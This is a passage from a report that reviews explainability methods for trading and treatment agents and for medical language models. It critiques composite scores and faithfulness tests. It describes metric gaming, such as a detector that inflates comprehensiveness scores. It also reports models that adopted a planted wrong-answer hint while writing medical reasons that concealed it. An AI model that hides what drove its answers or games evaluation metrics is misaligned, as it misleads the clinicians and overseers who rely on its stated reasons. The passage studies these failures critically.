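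Bougie and Ichise (2020) give an agent rules based on outside knowledge before training, and these rules serve as the explanation. A manager can read them, but training may change how the agent uses them. De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues suggest combining this approach with their own to see what training does to the rules. This would be worthwhile if someone also checked the explanation from their method against the agent.

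### Generated text and twelve novices

Charts of 200 inputs are hard to read, so Portelli asked three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to describe them in words. He chose 144 trading decisions, a third each from rising, falling and sideways markets. For each decision, he gave the models the agent's action and reward, the type of market, the results of the earlier analyses, and a list of the indicators that the text was allowed to mention.

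He then calculated the share of indicators named in each text that were missing from the list. The average ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-4o writing for experts to 43.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 telling novices what would have happened if an indicator had been different. Simple language did not always coincide with a low error rate.

Portelli acknowledges that this count misses wrong numbers, wrong directions and unsupported claims about causes. If a high RSI made the agent sell according to the record, but buy according to the text, the text still gets a perfect score because RSI is on the list. The count also doesn't test whether the record is correct, so a text can repeat an attribution accurately and still be wrong about the agent. The masking tests give little assurance that the attributions were right.

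Twelve people then read some of the explanations. They were mostly students and people early in their careers who had studied finance, worked in the field or traded shares, and Portelli classes them all as novices. Each person saw seven cards on subjects such as the SHAP values of one agent and the decision tree of another. Each card showed a chart first and then a text about the same content. The participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 and said which format they preferred.

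| Rating, averaged over participants | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Clarity of the explanations overall | 4.08 |
| Practical help in acting on them | 3.92 |
| Trust in the explanations overall | 3.75 |
| Individual cards: clear and easy to understand | 4.38 |
| Individual cards: would trust this in real trading | 3.13 |

Eleven of the 12 people would want both charts and text in a real trading assistant, and the other wanted only text. For working out the agent's reasoning, seven preferred both formats, five preferred text alone, and nobody preferred charts alone. The decision tree was an exception to the general preference for text, since eight people found the picture alone easiest to understand.

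These answers are useful for designing a display, but they don't show whether the text helped, because everyone saw the chart first and no group saw only one format. They also don't show whether anyone understood the agent correctly. The tree on the card belonged to the TD3 agent and matched its daily label only 57 per cent of the time, so a reader could follow the tree correctly and still be wrong about the agent on the other days.

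People found the cards much clearer than they found them trustworthy, which may be the most encouraging result. Several said they would use such an assistant alongside their own judgement and other sources. That caution was appropriate given how the explanations did in the masking tests, but the study does not show that participants were cautious for the right reasons.

Portelli also cites an experiment by García-Magariño and Bravo-Agapito (2024) in which 22 participants used a stock trading simulator with interactive charts and explanatory summaries. Their relative profits improved by about 20 per cent on average over repeated rounds. But people usually get better at a simulator with practice, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the explanations helped.

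None of the three studies here that explain trading agents tested its explanations with professional fund managers or in live trading. Portelli proposes studies with experts, auditors and regulators as future work.

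## Single scores for how explainable a treatment policy is

A hospital choosing between treatment agents would find it convenient to have a single explainability score for each. Singh (2024), in *Explainability Metrics in Reinforcement-Based Therapy Systems*, proposes one for agents that adjust behavioural therapy for conditions such as autism and ADHD. The paper offers little evidence for the score but gives explicit formulas, so readers can work out what raises it.

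### An index for therapy agents

Singh's agent receives signals such as gaze, pulse and tone of voice, and chooses the next step in the therapy. Its Explainability Index is a weighted sum:

$$\text{EI}=0.4\,\text{PT}+0.3\,\text{RA}+0.3\,\text{CA}$$

PT is policy transparency, which depends on how random the agent's choices are:

$$\text{PT}=1-\frac{H(\pi(a\mid s))}{H_{\max}}$$

H is entropy, a measure of randomness. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest if every action is equally likely. With four possible therapies, an agent that picks each 25 per cent of the time scores 0. An agent that picks one therapy 97 per cent of the time, and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, scores 0.88.

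RA is reward attribution, the average size of N SHAP contributions to the reward, ignoring their signs. CA is clinical alignment, the share of M decisions in which the agent's output is within some distance δ of the clinician's:

$$\text{RA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta r_i^{\text{SHAP}}\bigr|\qquad \text{CA}=\frac1M\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\bigl[\,|P_t^{\text{AI}}-P_t^{\text{clinician}}|<\delta\,\bigr]$$

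Singh calls a model highly interpretable if its index is at least 0.80, and reports results for three agents. The last column shows the index recalculated from its parts.

| Agent | PT | RA | CA | Reported index | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.615 |
| With a memory network as critic | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.703 |
| Proposed | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.826 |

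The sums are correct apart from rounding, but the abstract reports a 27 per cent gain in explainability and the text reports 36 per cent. A rise from 0.61 to 0.83 is 36 per cent. The 27 per cent figure may come from dividing the increase by the new score instead of the old one. The abstract also claims a 19 per cent fall in misclassified actions, but the results section contains no error rates.

The source of the table's values is also unclear. The paper describes no dataset, no patients and no clinicians whose recommendations the agent could have matched, and it doesn't give the value of δ, so nobody could repeat the calculation. Singh concludes that the results confirm that these measures can enhance clinicians' trust, but the paper reports no measurement of trust.

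### What the index rewards

Any agent without randomness gets the maximum policy transparency score of 1, whether it gives every patient the same therapy or chooses therapies with a complicated network. The AI Clinician would score 1 because its table lists one pair of doses for each state, even though clinicians struggled to see why it recommended those doses. If only two therapies are available, choosing between them by tossing a fair coin would score 0, although anyone can understand that rule.

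Entropy measures how random an agent's choices are within a single state. Singh argues that lower entropy makes an agent more stable and its recommendations easier to predict. But a policy with no randomness could still switch therapies whenever a patient's pulse goes from 80 to 81, and a clinician who didn't know this rule couldn't predict the switch.

Reward attribution depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the SHAP contributions ten times larger. The proposed agent's reward attribution would rise from 0.79 to 7.9, and its index from 0.83 to 2.96. Normalising the contributions could prevent this, but Singh's paper does not describe that step.

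Even normalised contributions could be large and wrong. Swapping the labels on a SHAP chart, so that the contribution of gaze appeared next to pulse, would not change the average size of the contributions, so the index can't distinguish a correct chart from a scrambled one. In the two-drug example, the figures that misled the doctor about the choice of drug were 4 for lactate and 3 for blood pressure, an average of 3.5. The correct figures for the choice were 0 and 2, an average of 1, so the misleading figures would score higher. This part of the index measures how much each input contributes to the reward, not to the choice of therapy, although Singh describes it as clarifying causal links between inputs and therapies.

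Clinical alignment measures how closely an agent's choices match those of clinicians, and doesn't involve the explanation. An agent that copies clinicians gets a perfect score even if its explanation is a random list of measurements. The score also drops if the agent finds a better therapy than the clinicians' usual choice. Agreement with clinicians may be worth reporting as a check on the policy, but it shouldn't count as evidence that anyone can understand the policy.

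Adding the parts together creates further problems. An agent that copies clinicians without any randomness scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70 before anyone has computed an explanation. It then needs an RA of only 0.34 to count as highly interpretable, which it could reach through a change in the units of the reward. An agent with full marks for PT and RA could pass while agreeing with clinicians in only about a third of cases. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) identifies the basic problem in combining criteria as whether a high score on one may make up for a low score on another.

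Singh doesn't justify the weights, but the proposed agent leads on every part of the score in this table, so it would come first whatever the weights. Singh doesn't justify the 0.80 threshold either. Few measures come with clear thresholds or benchmarks for a good explanation, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations.

### A score for tuberculosis models

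Da Silva Filho, Falcão and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Tuberculosis Treatment Abandonment Prediction*, also use a weighted score. They trained models on 103,846 patient records from São Paulo state in Brazil to predict who would abandon treatment, and rated how interpretable each model was:

$$I=0.3T+0.25D+0.2A+0.25P$$

T is transparency, D is decomposability (roughly, whether a person can understand each piece of the model), A is algorithmic transparency and P is the quality of post hoc explanations. The paper doesn't say who scored these four components or how, so readers can't recalculate the results as they can for Singh's index. The published scores also vary within the paper. In the table below, F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of predicted abandonments that were real with the share of real abandonments that the model found.

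| Model | Interpretability in the text | Interpretability in the tables | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| "XAI-enhanced" model with SHAP and LIME | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| All approaches combined | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The most accurate system scored at most 0.72 for interpretability, and a less accurate model scored 0.95. Yet the abstract says that the study kept interpretability above 0.90, and the conclusion mentions the combined system's F1 of 0.82 alongside 95 per cent interpretability.

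Da Silva Filho and colleagues present the score of 0.95 as a breakthrough because the XAI-enhanced model was about as accurate as XGBoost. They don't identify the model to which they added SHAP and LIME. If it was XGBoost, the score seems impossible under their own formula. Adding explanations to a finished model can improve P but doesn't change the model itself, so T, D and A presumably stay the same. P has a weight of 0.25, so if each part runs from 0 to 1, explanations could raise XGBoost's score from 0.20 to 0.45 at most. A score of 0.95 would require a model that people could already understand, or raters who scored the model higher on T, D and A because of the accompanying charts.

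The paper also reports that the improvement in interpretability was highly significant, based on a test that compares many pairs of scores. But it gives only one interpretability score per model, so it is unclear what the test compared.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a consistent explanation. One part of the paper lists drug addiction, HIV status, gender, type of treatment and alcoholism as the most important SHAP features. Another part lists social vulnerability, earlier treatment, other illnesses, access to care and a combination of age and gender. The lists may describe different models, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A health worker deciding whom to help would need to know which list to use.

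The decision tree, which scored 0.90, may have a more serious fault. Its first split is on whether the patient had less than 45 days of treatment. Patients who abandon treatment early have short treatments, so if the records gave the final duration, that input partly revealed the outcome. The researchers say they used only information available before the outcome, but because the tree is readable, a reader can at least see the possible problem and ask about it. The score of 0.90 doesn't convey this advantage.

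The reinforcement learning agent's score has little to do with explaining treatment choices. The agent could choose among twelve kinds of support, including counselling, financial incentives and supervised doses, but the researchers graded it on predicting treatment abandonment, like the other models. They didn't test whether a health worker could tell why it chose counselling over supervised doses.

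### Paying an agent to behave as expected

Researchers can also try to build explainability into the reward. Wendimu (2025), in *Optimizing Explainable Deep Q-Learning via SHAP, LIME, & Policy Visualization*, a master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, trained agents to trade Apple shares and solve two simple control problems. The thesis describes its method as aligning the reward with explanations, which suggests that the agent earns more when it agrees with SHAP or LIME. Neither method enters the reward. The trading reward is

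$$r_t=(\text{net worth}_t-\text{starting balance})-1000\,m_t$$

where mₜ is 1 if the agent buys when the news about Apple is clearly negative or sells when it is clearly positive, and 0 otherwise. A program scores the tone of the headlines. In one of the control problems, Acrobot, the agent swings a jointed pendulum and pays a penalty for pushing against the direction of its movement.

After training, SHAP ranked news sentiment as the trading agent's most important input, and Wendimu takes this as validation of the reward. The ranking may well be correct, since a 1,000-point penalty for ignoring the news would train the agent to use it. But a correct ranking would show that the penalty changed the policy, not that the explanation became more accurate or the policy easier to understand. If the agent could see the date and lost points for buying on Tuesdays, the day of the week might rank highly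 too.

The other results are hard to interpret. Wendimu defines fidelity as the average distance between the agent's Q values and LIME's approximation of them, so lower is better, but reports 0.3114 as moderate agreement. The match is nearly perfect if 0.3114 is an error in Q values built from dollar amounts and penalties of 1,000, but poor if it is the share of variation that LIME explains, which is how the thesis reports fidelity for the control problems. Wendimu also planned to measure how well SHAP and LIME agreed, but dropped this measure because the results were unstable. In the one trading decision that the thesis explains with LIME, share prices mattered most and sentiment less.

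The explainable agent's return is 154.32 per cent in the abstract but 4.44 per cent in the table of results, where an agent trained without the penalty returned 9.82 per cent. The explainable agent did nothing on 2,188 of 2,199 steps, so there were only 11 trades to explain. The penalty probably didn't cause this inactivity, even though doing nothing avoids the penalty completely, because the other agent traded almost as rarely.

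In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the explainable agent earned an average reward of 192 over the last 50 episodes and the baseline earned 145. Wendimu attributes the difference to training that took explainability into account. A caption does mention "explainability-aware rewards", but according to the method chapter, the reward for this task had no explainability penalty, and SHAP and LIME were applied after training. If the chapter is right, the explanations can't have caused the improvement.

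### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that even a score shown to track explanation quality in today's systems may stop tracking it once developers build new systems to raise that score.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a score can easily rise without the explanation improving. The paper used text classifiers whose explanations highlight the most important words. Comprehensiveness, a common measure, is how much deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 per cent confident without those words, the score is 0.3.

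Reviews look different once their highlighted words are deleted, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these altered reviews and attached it to the classifier. When the detector identifies one, it sets the confidence to zero, which raises the score in the example from 0.3 to 0.7. The classifier's predictions and explanations for normal reviews stay the same. The table shows the effect on film reviews.

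| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness before | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights scored higher with the detector than LIME did without it. Hsia and colleagues built the detector deliberately and did not test reinforcement learning agents, so their result does not show that a treatment agent would learn the same behavior. But altered patient records can also look unlike real ones, so an agent trained to score well on removal tests could learn to respond differently to altered records than to real ones.

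Optimising for a measure isn't always so harmful. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search for the explanations that score highest on two measures. These explanations also did well on three of four other measures, which suggests that the search had not merely exploited quirks of the two target measures. On the fourth, random explanations scored best, which casts more doubt on that measure than on the search. However, the search could change only the explanations, whereas an agent that trains on a score can change its policy, which determines how the patient is treated.

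A therapy agent trained to raise Singh's transparency index could do so by becoming less random and copying clinicians more closely. Suppose it chooses one therapy 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent because their estimated values are close. It could raise the index by choosing the first therapy every time, but the clinician would then lose a sign that the decision was close.

### What a useful score would need

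None of this rules out a single score. An auditor can't study every chart for every version of an agent, and a sudden fall in a well-tested score after an update would be a good reason to look more closely. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that reliable measures are also needed to check whether systems comply with explainability rules. Governments have long used composite scores to compare countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* explains how to build them. Its steps include putting the parts on a common scale, choosing weights, and testing how much the result depends on these choices.

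A hospital comparing agents would need to know whether a reasonable change in the weights would change the ranking. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), which evaluates language models, combines accuracy with measures of faithfulness and reports the result with three different weights, so readers can choose the one that matches their priorities. Before combining the measures, it rescales each one so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. This puts the measures on the same scale, but makes the score depend on which models are in the comparison. If two agents score 0.6 and 0.8 on some measure, their rescaled scores are 0 and 1. If a third agent that scores 0.2 is added, the first agent's rescaled score rises from 0 to 0.67, although the agent itself hasn't changed. A hospital could therefore use a score like this to rank agents, but not to set a fixed pass mark such as 0.80.

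The developers should also explain what the score means. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) combines four signals to rate how closely each piece of evidence matches a language model's answer. It describes the signals' weights as a prior assumption and warns that a score of 0.70 does not mean a source contributed 70 per cent of the answer.

A score also has to be low for deliberately bad explanations. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), randomly generated explanations rank particularly well on two measures based on changing the inputs. Huber and colleagues had a similar result with random saliency maps in one of their Atari tests. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) judges an explanation by how its score compares with those of the alternatives, which makes a score such as 0.83 easier to interpret. If most random explanations for the same agent scored 0.80, 0.83 would be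 unimpressive. For a treatment agent, the bad examples should include charts with swapped labels and charts copied from another patient, because these would look reasonable to a doctor.

Even a score that passes these tests may not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. SARFA's saliency maps, for example, did well in automated tests but poorly with people. A composite score could replace the objective tests that Gyevnar and Towers recommend only if it predicted the results of those tests. Researchers would need to compare several explanations with clearly different scores and show that people make better decisions with the higher-scoring ones. Satisfaction ratings would be a weak substitute for measuring those decisions. Neither Singh nor Da Silva Filho and colleagues report testing whether higher scores lead to better decisions.

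For an audit, separate results may be more useful than one number. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) proposes several measures for different purposes, such as checking how widely an agent's rule for an action applies. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) records each aspect of a system separately. In one example, a taxi system combines a planner, whose decisions people can explain reliably, with a deep reinforcement learning module that offers no explanation. The scoresheet marks the truthfulness of explanations as high for the planner and not applicable for the learning module. An average would give the whole system a middling score, which wouldn't show an auditor that one module was unexplained.

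## Medical language models that write their own reasons

A language model can write its own reasons for its advice in ordinary English. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train these models to question a patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. The state is the text so far, the action is the next message, and the reward usually depends on whether the final diagnosis is right. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of text that led to a high reward.

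When a medical language model writes its own reasons, they are part of the policy's output, so training shapes them along with the advice. If the reward depends on how the reasons read, the model will learn to write reasons that score well. A SHAP chart, by contrast, is calculated separately from a finished policy, so its appearance has no effect on the policy.

Reasons written before a diagnosis may also affect it, because a language model produces one word at a time and each word depends on the ones before it. But the model may already favour a diagnosis after the first lines of a case, and the reasons may then make no difference.

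### A reward for collecting evidence

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained a fairly small language model to diagnose rare diseases in simulated patients they built from published case reports. The model can ask up to ten questions. It then has 20 turns to choose from 21 physical examinations, 42 tests, eight specialist departments and a search of the medical literature. At every turn it writes its reasoning and then one action.

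The model first learned to imitate 1,287 consultations, including the written reasoning, that came mainly from two other language models. Reinforcement learning followed. The reward for a diagnosis was

$$R=d\,\bigl(0.10+0.90\sqrt{c}\bigr)$$

where d is 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a doubtful match and 0 for a wrong one. The share c counts how many of the patient's image records, such as scans, the model has obtained a specialist's report on. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. Reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

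To test whether the model checks its evidence, the researchers sometimes replaced the image it had ordered with one of the wrong type or body part. The model received a reward of up to 0.90 for detecting the swap and a penalty of 0.10 for making a diagnosis after accepting the wrong image.

The table shows results on 2,500 cases without swapped images, except for the last column.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct, with at least half the test findings | Test findings obtained | Wrong body part noticed |
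|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% | 73.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 88.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate and more thorough, but worse at detecting when an image showed the wrong body part. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this decline and note that the models weren't all tested on the same swapped images, which complicates the comparison.

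The model is rewarded for obtaining a report, even if it does not use it. Suppose the model already favours lymphoma after the interview, then obtains a scan report and answers "lymphoma", as it would have whatever the report contained. It still receives the full reward, and its reasoning can still cite the scan. The reasoning is not rewarded separately, but the model writes it in the same message as the action, so training reinforces both, whether or not the reasoning contributed to the action.

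The paper includes a sample consultation with a man who has a hard, painless lump in a testicle. The model is instructed to identify the highest-priority missing information, and ten of its first eleven pieces of reasoning begin with almost those words. The seventh lists changes in the testicle's size, pain and heaviness as missing information, although the man had just answered questions about all three. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the conversation, but can't tell from it whether the reasoning led to the question that followed.

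### Two physicians and 200 consultations

Two senior physicians then reviewed 200 of the model's consultations, including the evidence it had received and the reasoning at each turn. They scored three aspects from 1 to 5.

| Aspect | Average | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation of findings | 4.33 | 79.0% | 4.0% |
| Use of evidence and revision of the diagnosis | 4.06 | 72.0% | 5.5% |
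| Cited findings were really in the evidence received | 4.39 | 83.0% | 6.0% |

Of the 200 consultations, 67.0 per cent scored at least 4 on all three aspects. However, the sample included only consultations whose diagnoses an automatic evaluator had already accepted as correct or largely correct. In the main test, only 37.1 per cent of diagnoses were correct. If the evaluator accepted about the same share of all consultations here, about a quarter of them (67 per cent of 37.1 per cent) are known to score well. Nobody scored the rest, so the share of all consultations that would score well could be anywhere from 25 to 88 per cent.

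The true figure is probably well below 67 per cent, because a model that reaches the wrong diagnosis has often misread or ignored a finding. The selection also removed the cases that matter most for safety, in which the model gives a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. A doctor treating a patient can't exclude those cases, because the correct diagnosis isn't yet known.

The physicians also saw the correct diagnosis during the review, and reasoning tends to look better when the reader knows its conclusion is right. Zhan and colleagues give no figure for how closely the two physicians agreed. The physicians reviewed no consultations produced by the model before reinforcement learning, so their scores can't show whether the training improved its reasoning.

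### What a reviewer cannot see

Even if the sample had been random and the physicians had not known the answers, the review would show only that the reasoning was plausible. Two models could produce the same consultation word for word, in which they order a scan, quote the report and diagnose lymphoma. Suppose only one of them would have changed its diagnosis if the scan had been clear. Any physician would have to give both consultations the same score, although the reasoning is faithful in one and misleading in the other. The difference appears only when somebody changes the scan report and runs both models again.

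*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, similarly argues that a model can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause its answer, and that researchers should test faithfulness by intervening instead of scoring the text.

Physicians' ratings are still useful because the first score can expose medical errors, and the third, which checks the reasoning against the record, can expose invented findings.

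### Removing one fact from a medical question

The Atari researchers tested a claim about an agent by changing the state of a game. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) similarly test a language model's explanations by changing facts, which they call concepts, in a written question. A second model lists the facts and rewrites the question with one changed or removed. The researchers then compare how much each fact affects the first model's answers with how often its explanations cite that fact.

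Let x be the question, C one of its facts, V the possible values of that fact, and V′ the same values without the real one. The causal effect of the fact is

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{C\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here P(Y | x) gives the probability of each answer, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. If a model chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and removing a fact makes it choose each answer half the time, the effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

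The effect that the explanations imply is the probability that they cite the fact as an influence, averaged over the original and altered questions:

$$\text{EE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}P\bigl(C\text{ cited}\mid x_{C\to c'}\bigr)$$

Faithfulness for the question is the correlation between the two across all its facts:

$$\mathcal F(x)=\text{corr}\bigl(\text{CE}(x,\cdot),\,\text{EE}(x,\cdot)\bigr)$$

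It is high if the explanations mostly cite the facts that matter most, and negative if they mostly cite the ones that matter least.

Matton and colleagues applied the test to 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They only removed facts from the cases, rather than altering them, because it is hard to judge how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer.

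| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The explanations were somewhat informative on average, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

In one case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, is alert and oriented on arrival, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question is which long-term treatment is best.

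| Fact | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations never cited the patient's alertness, the fact with the largest effect on its answers. A physician would probably accept an explanation based on the patient's vital signs and refusal of treatment, since both are relevant, and would have no reason to suspect that another fact had mattered more. The scores for this question were −0.27 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4o, but the interval for each includes zero. GPT-4o's score is especially hard to interpret because all the facts had small effects on its answers, and a correlation ignores the size of the effects.

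The test can also miss facts that a model uses. If two facts point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both will appear unimportant. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also found occasional errors in the rewritten questions. In the example, one sentence reports that the patient is alert and anorexic, so a careless rewrite could have removed both facts.

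### Simpler tests on newer models

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to quote the part of the question it relied on for every step of its reasoning. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again, the answer changed about 10 per cent of the time.

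Exam cases often contain several clues to the same answer, so this doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the steps were false. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe the figure as a lower bound. They also conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Their conclusion compares shares of different groups. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The published figures imply that removing a step spoiled roughly 5 per cent of the right answers and corrected 33 per cent of the wrong ones, so the model lost four or five right answers and gained two or three.

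Their other main test is more convincing because the researchers introduced the cause themselves, by adding a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost none |

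It isn't surprising that models trained to follow instructions use a hint. But when a hint had produced their answer, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini usually gave medical reasons for it, so a reader who saw only those reasons would not learn about the hint. A program searched the explanations for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones. Hospital notes also contain hints, such as a referring doctor's suspected diagnosis, but researchers would have to test whether these have the same effect.

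Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians to rate the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. ChatGPT-5 scored highest for accuracy and completeness. The physicians didn't rate the explanations from the hint test, so the study can't show how often they would have approved an unfaithful one.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used another version of the test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and Google's medical model MedGemma, to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the concepts behind each answer. When the researchers removed the named concepts one at a time, the answer changed in 23.3 per cent of cases.

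Some of these changes were probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated the same unaltered question ten times, an average of about 12 per cent of answers across the six models differed from the usual one. The paper's worked example counts the concepts DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among the causes, but neither term appears in the case as printed. There was nothing to remove, so the changed answers can't be evidence that the model relied on those words.

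Chance could also explain the paper's most striking result, that removing a concept changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8 per cent) than when it had been right (21.2 per cent). Bolla and colleagues suggest that correct answers often come from shortcuts. But models tend to be less consistent on hard questions, so their wrong answers would change more often even if nothing were removed. Matton and colleagues' method is better in this respect because it compares two sets of 50 answers instead of two single answers.

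### Training that rewards the reasons

Some researchers reward the written reasons directly. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a model that gets a higher reward if the medical passages it retrieved support what it writes. The paper checks whether the model learned to exploit this reward by writing vaguely or copying. The model named 2.3 medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for a version rewarded only for results, so it had not become vaguer. Its overlap with the retrieved text was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a version trained only on examples and 0.26 for the one rewarded only for results. This suggests that it used the sources slightly more closely but did not copy them wholesale.

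*Clinical-R1* (2025) rewards reasons that cite details of the case and reject the alternative diagnoses. Both methods should reduce invented findings. *Clinical-R1* calls the quality it measures medical faithfulness, but this means that the reasons match the patient's case, not that they show how the model chose its diagnosis. A model could choose a diagnosis from one detail, then cite five others, reject every alternative, and still receive the full reward.

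Using human ratings as the reward has the same limitation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can improve faithfulness in some settings but doesn't explicitly aim for it. It also describes methods that do, including training the model so that its answer depends on its stated reasons.

The reward can instead depend on what readers do. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a non-medical task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They collected 21,263 judgements from volunteers who saw hints written by language models, and trained a program to predict the judgements. They then rewarded a language model for writing hints that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a randomised experiment, people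 who saw the new hints were right 63.7 per cent of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than with hints from other training methods.

These hints are useful in the sense of this report, but they may work by revealing the model's answer. If the model classifies a text as AI-written, its hint can be to look for stiff, repetitive phrasing, and the reader will probably reach the same conclusion. When the model is wrong, such a hint would mislead the reader. The reward also requires a known right answer for every training example, which is often available for a diagnosis but usually not for a choice between fluids and vasopressors.

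## What a clinical or market test of explanations requires

To test whether an agent's explanations help, researchers have to keep its advice the same and change only the explanation that accompanies it. If a hospital ran a large trial of a dosing agent and found that patients did better, it still wouldn't know whether the explanations had helped, because the doctors might have followed good doses without reading the reasons.

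### The same advice, with and without a reason

Suppose researchers randomly assign doctors to one of four displays and give all of them the same simulated patients.

| Display | What a comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|
| Patient's data | – |
| Data and recommended dose | Whether the advice changes decisions |
| Data, dose and an explanation copied from another patient | Whether having any explanation changes decisions |
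| Data, dose and the agent's explanation for this patient | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

The copied explanation is a control, like the empty sentences in the chess lesson. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether doctors decided better because they learned something or because the extra reading slowed them down. Researchers shouldn't show doctors a false explanation for a real patient, so they should use this control only in simulations. A trial on a ward can still compare showing the dose alone with showing the dose and its real explanation.

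Some of the advice in the test has to be wrong, because if every recommendation is sound, the display that leads doctors to accept the most advice will look best. Suppose doctors who see only the recommended dose accept 70 per cent of sound advice and 30 per cent of unsafe advice. If adding an explanation changes these figures to 60 and 20 per cent, it may just have made doctors warier of all advice. If the figures become 70 and 20 per cent, the explanation has helped them tell sound advice from unsafe advice.

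Where possible, the test should use wrong advice that the agent itself produced, shown with the explanation computed for that mistake, rather than invented advice as in the Imperial simulation. Experts who haven't seen the advice should rate the possible treatments beforehand, as they did in the larger sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues. The mistakes should include doses that look reasonable as well as extreme ones.

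Each doctor should work either with explanations or without them for the whole test. Testing every doctor both ways takes fewer people, but a doctor who has read twenty explanations has learned something about how the agent behaves and will use that knowledge on the next patient, even with the explanation hidden. The test would then understate how useful the explanations are.

This design measures usefulness and appropriate reliance, not faithfulness. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should alter the patients' measurements and check that the advice changes as the explanations imply. Otherwise, a false explanation might happen to steer doctors away from the particular mistakes in the experiment, and a hospital would then rely on it to prevent other mistakes.

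### Two studies of insulin dosing

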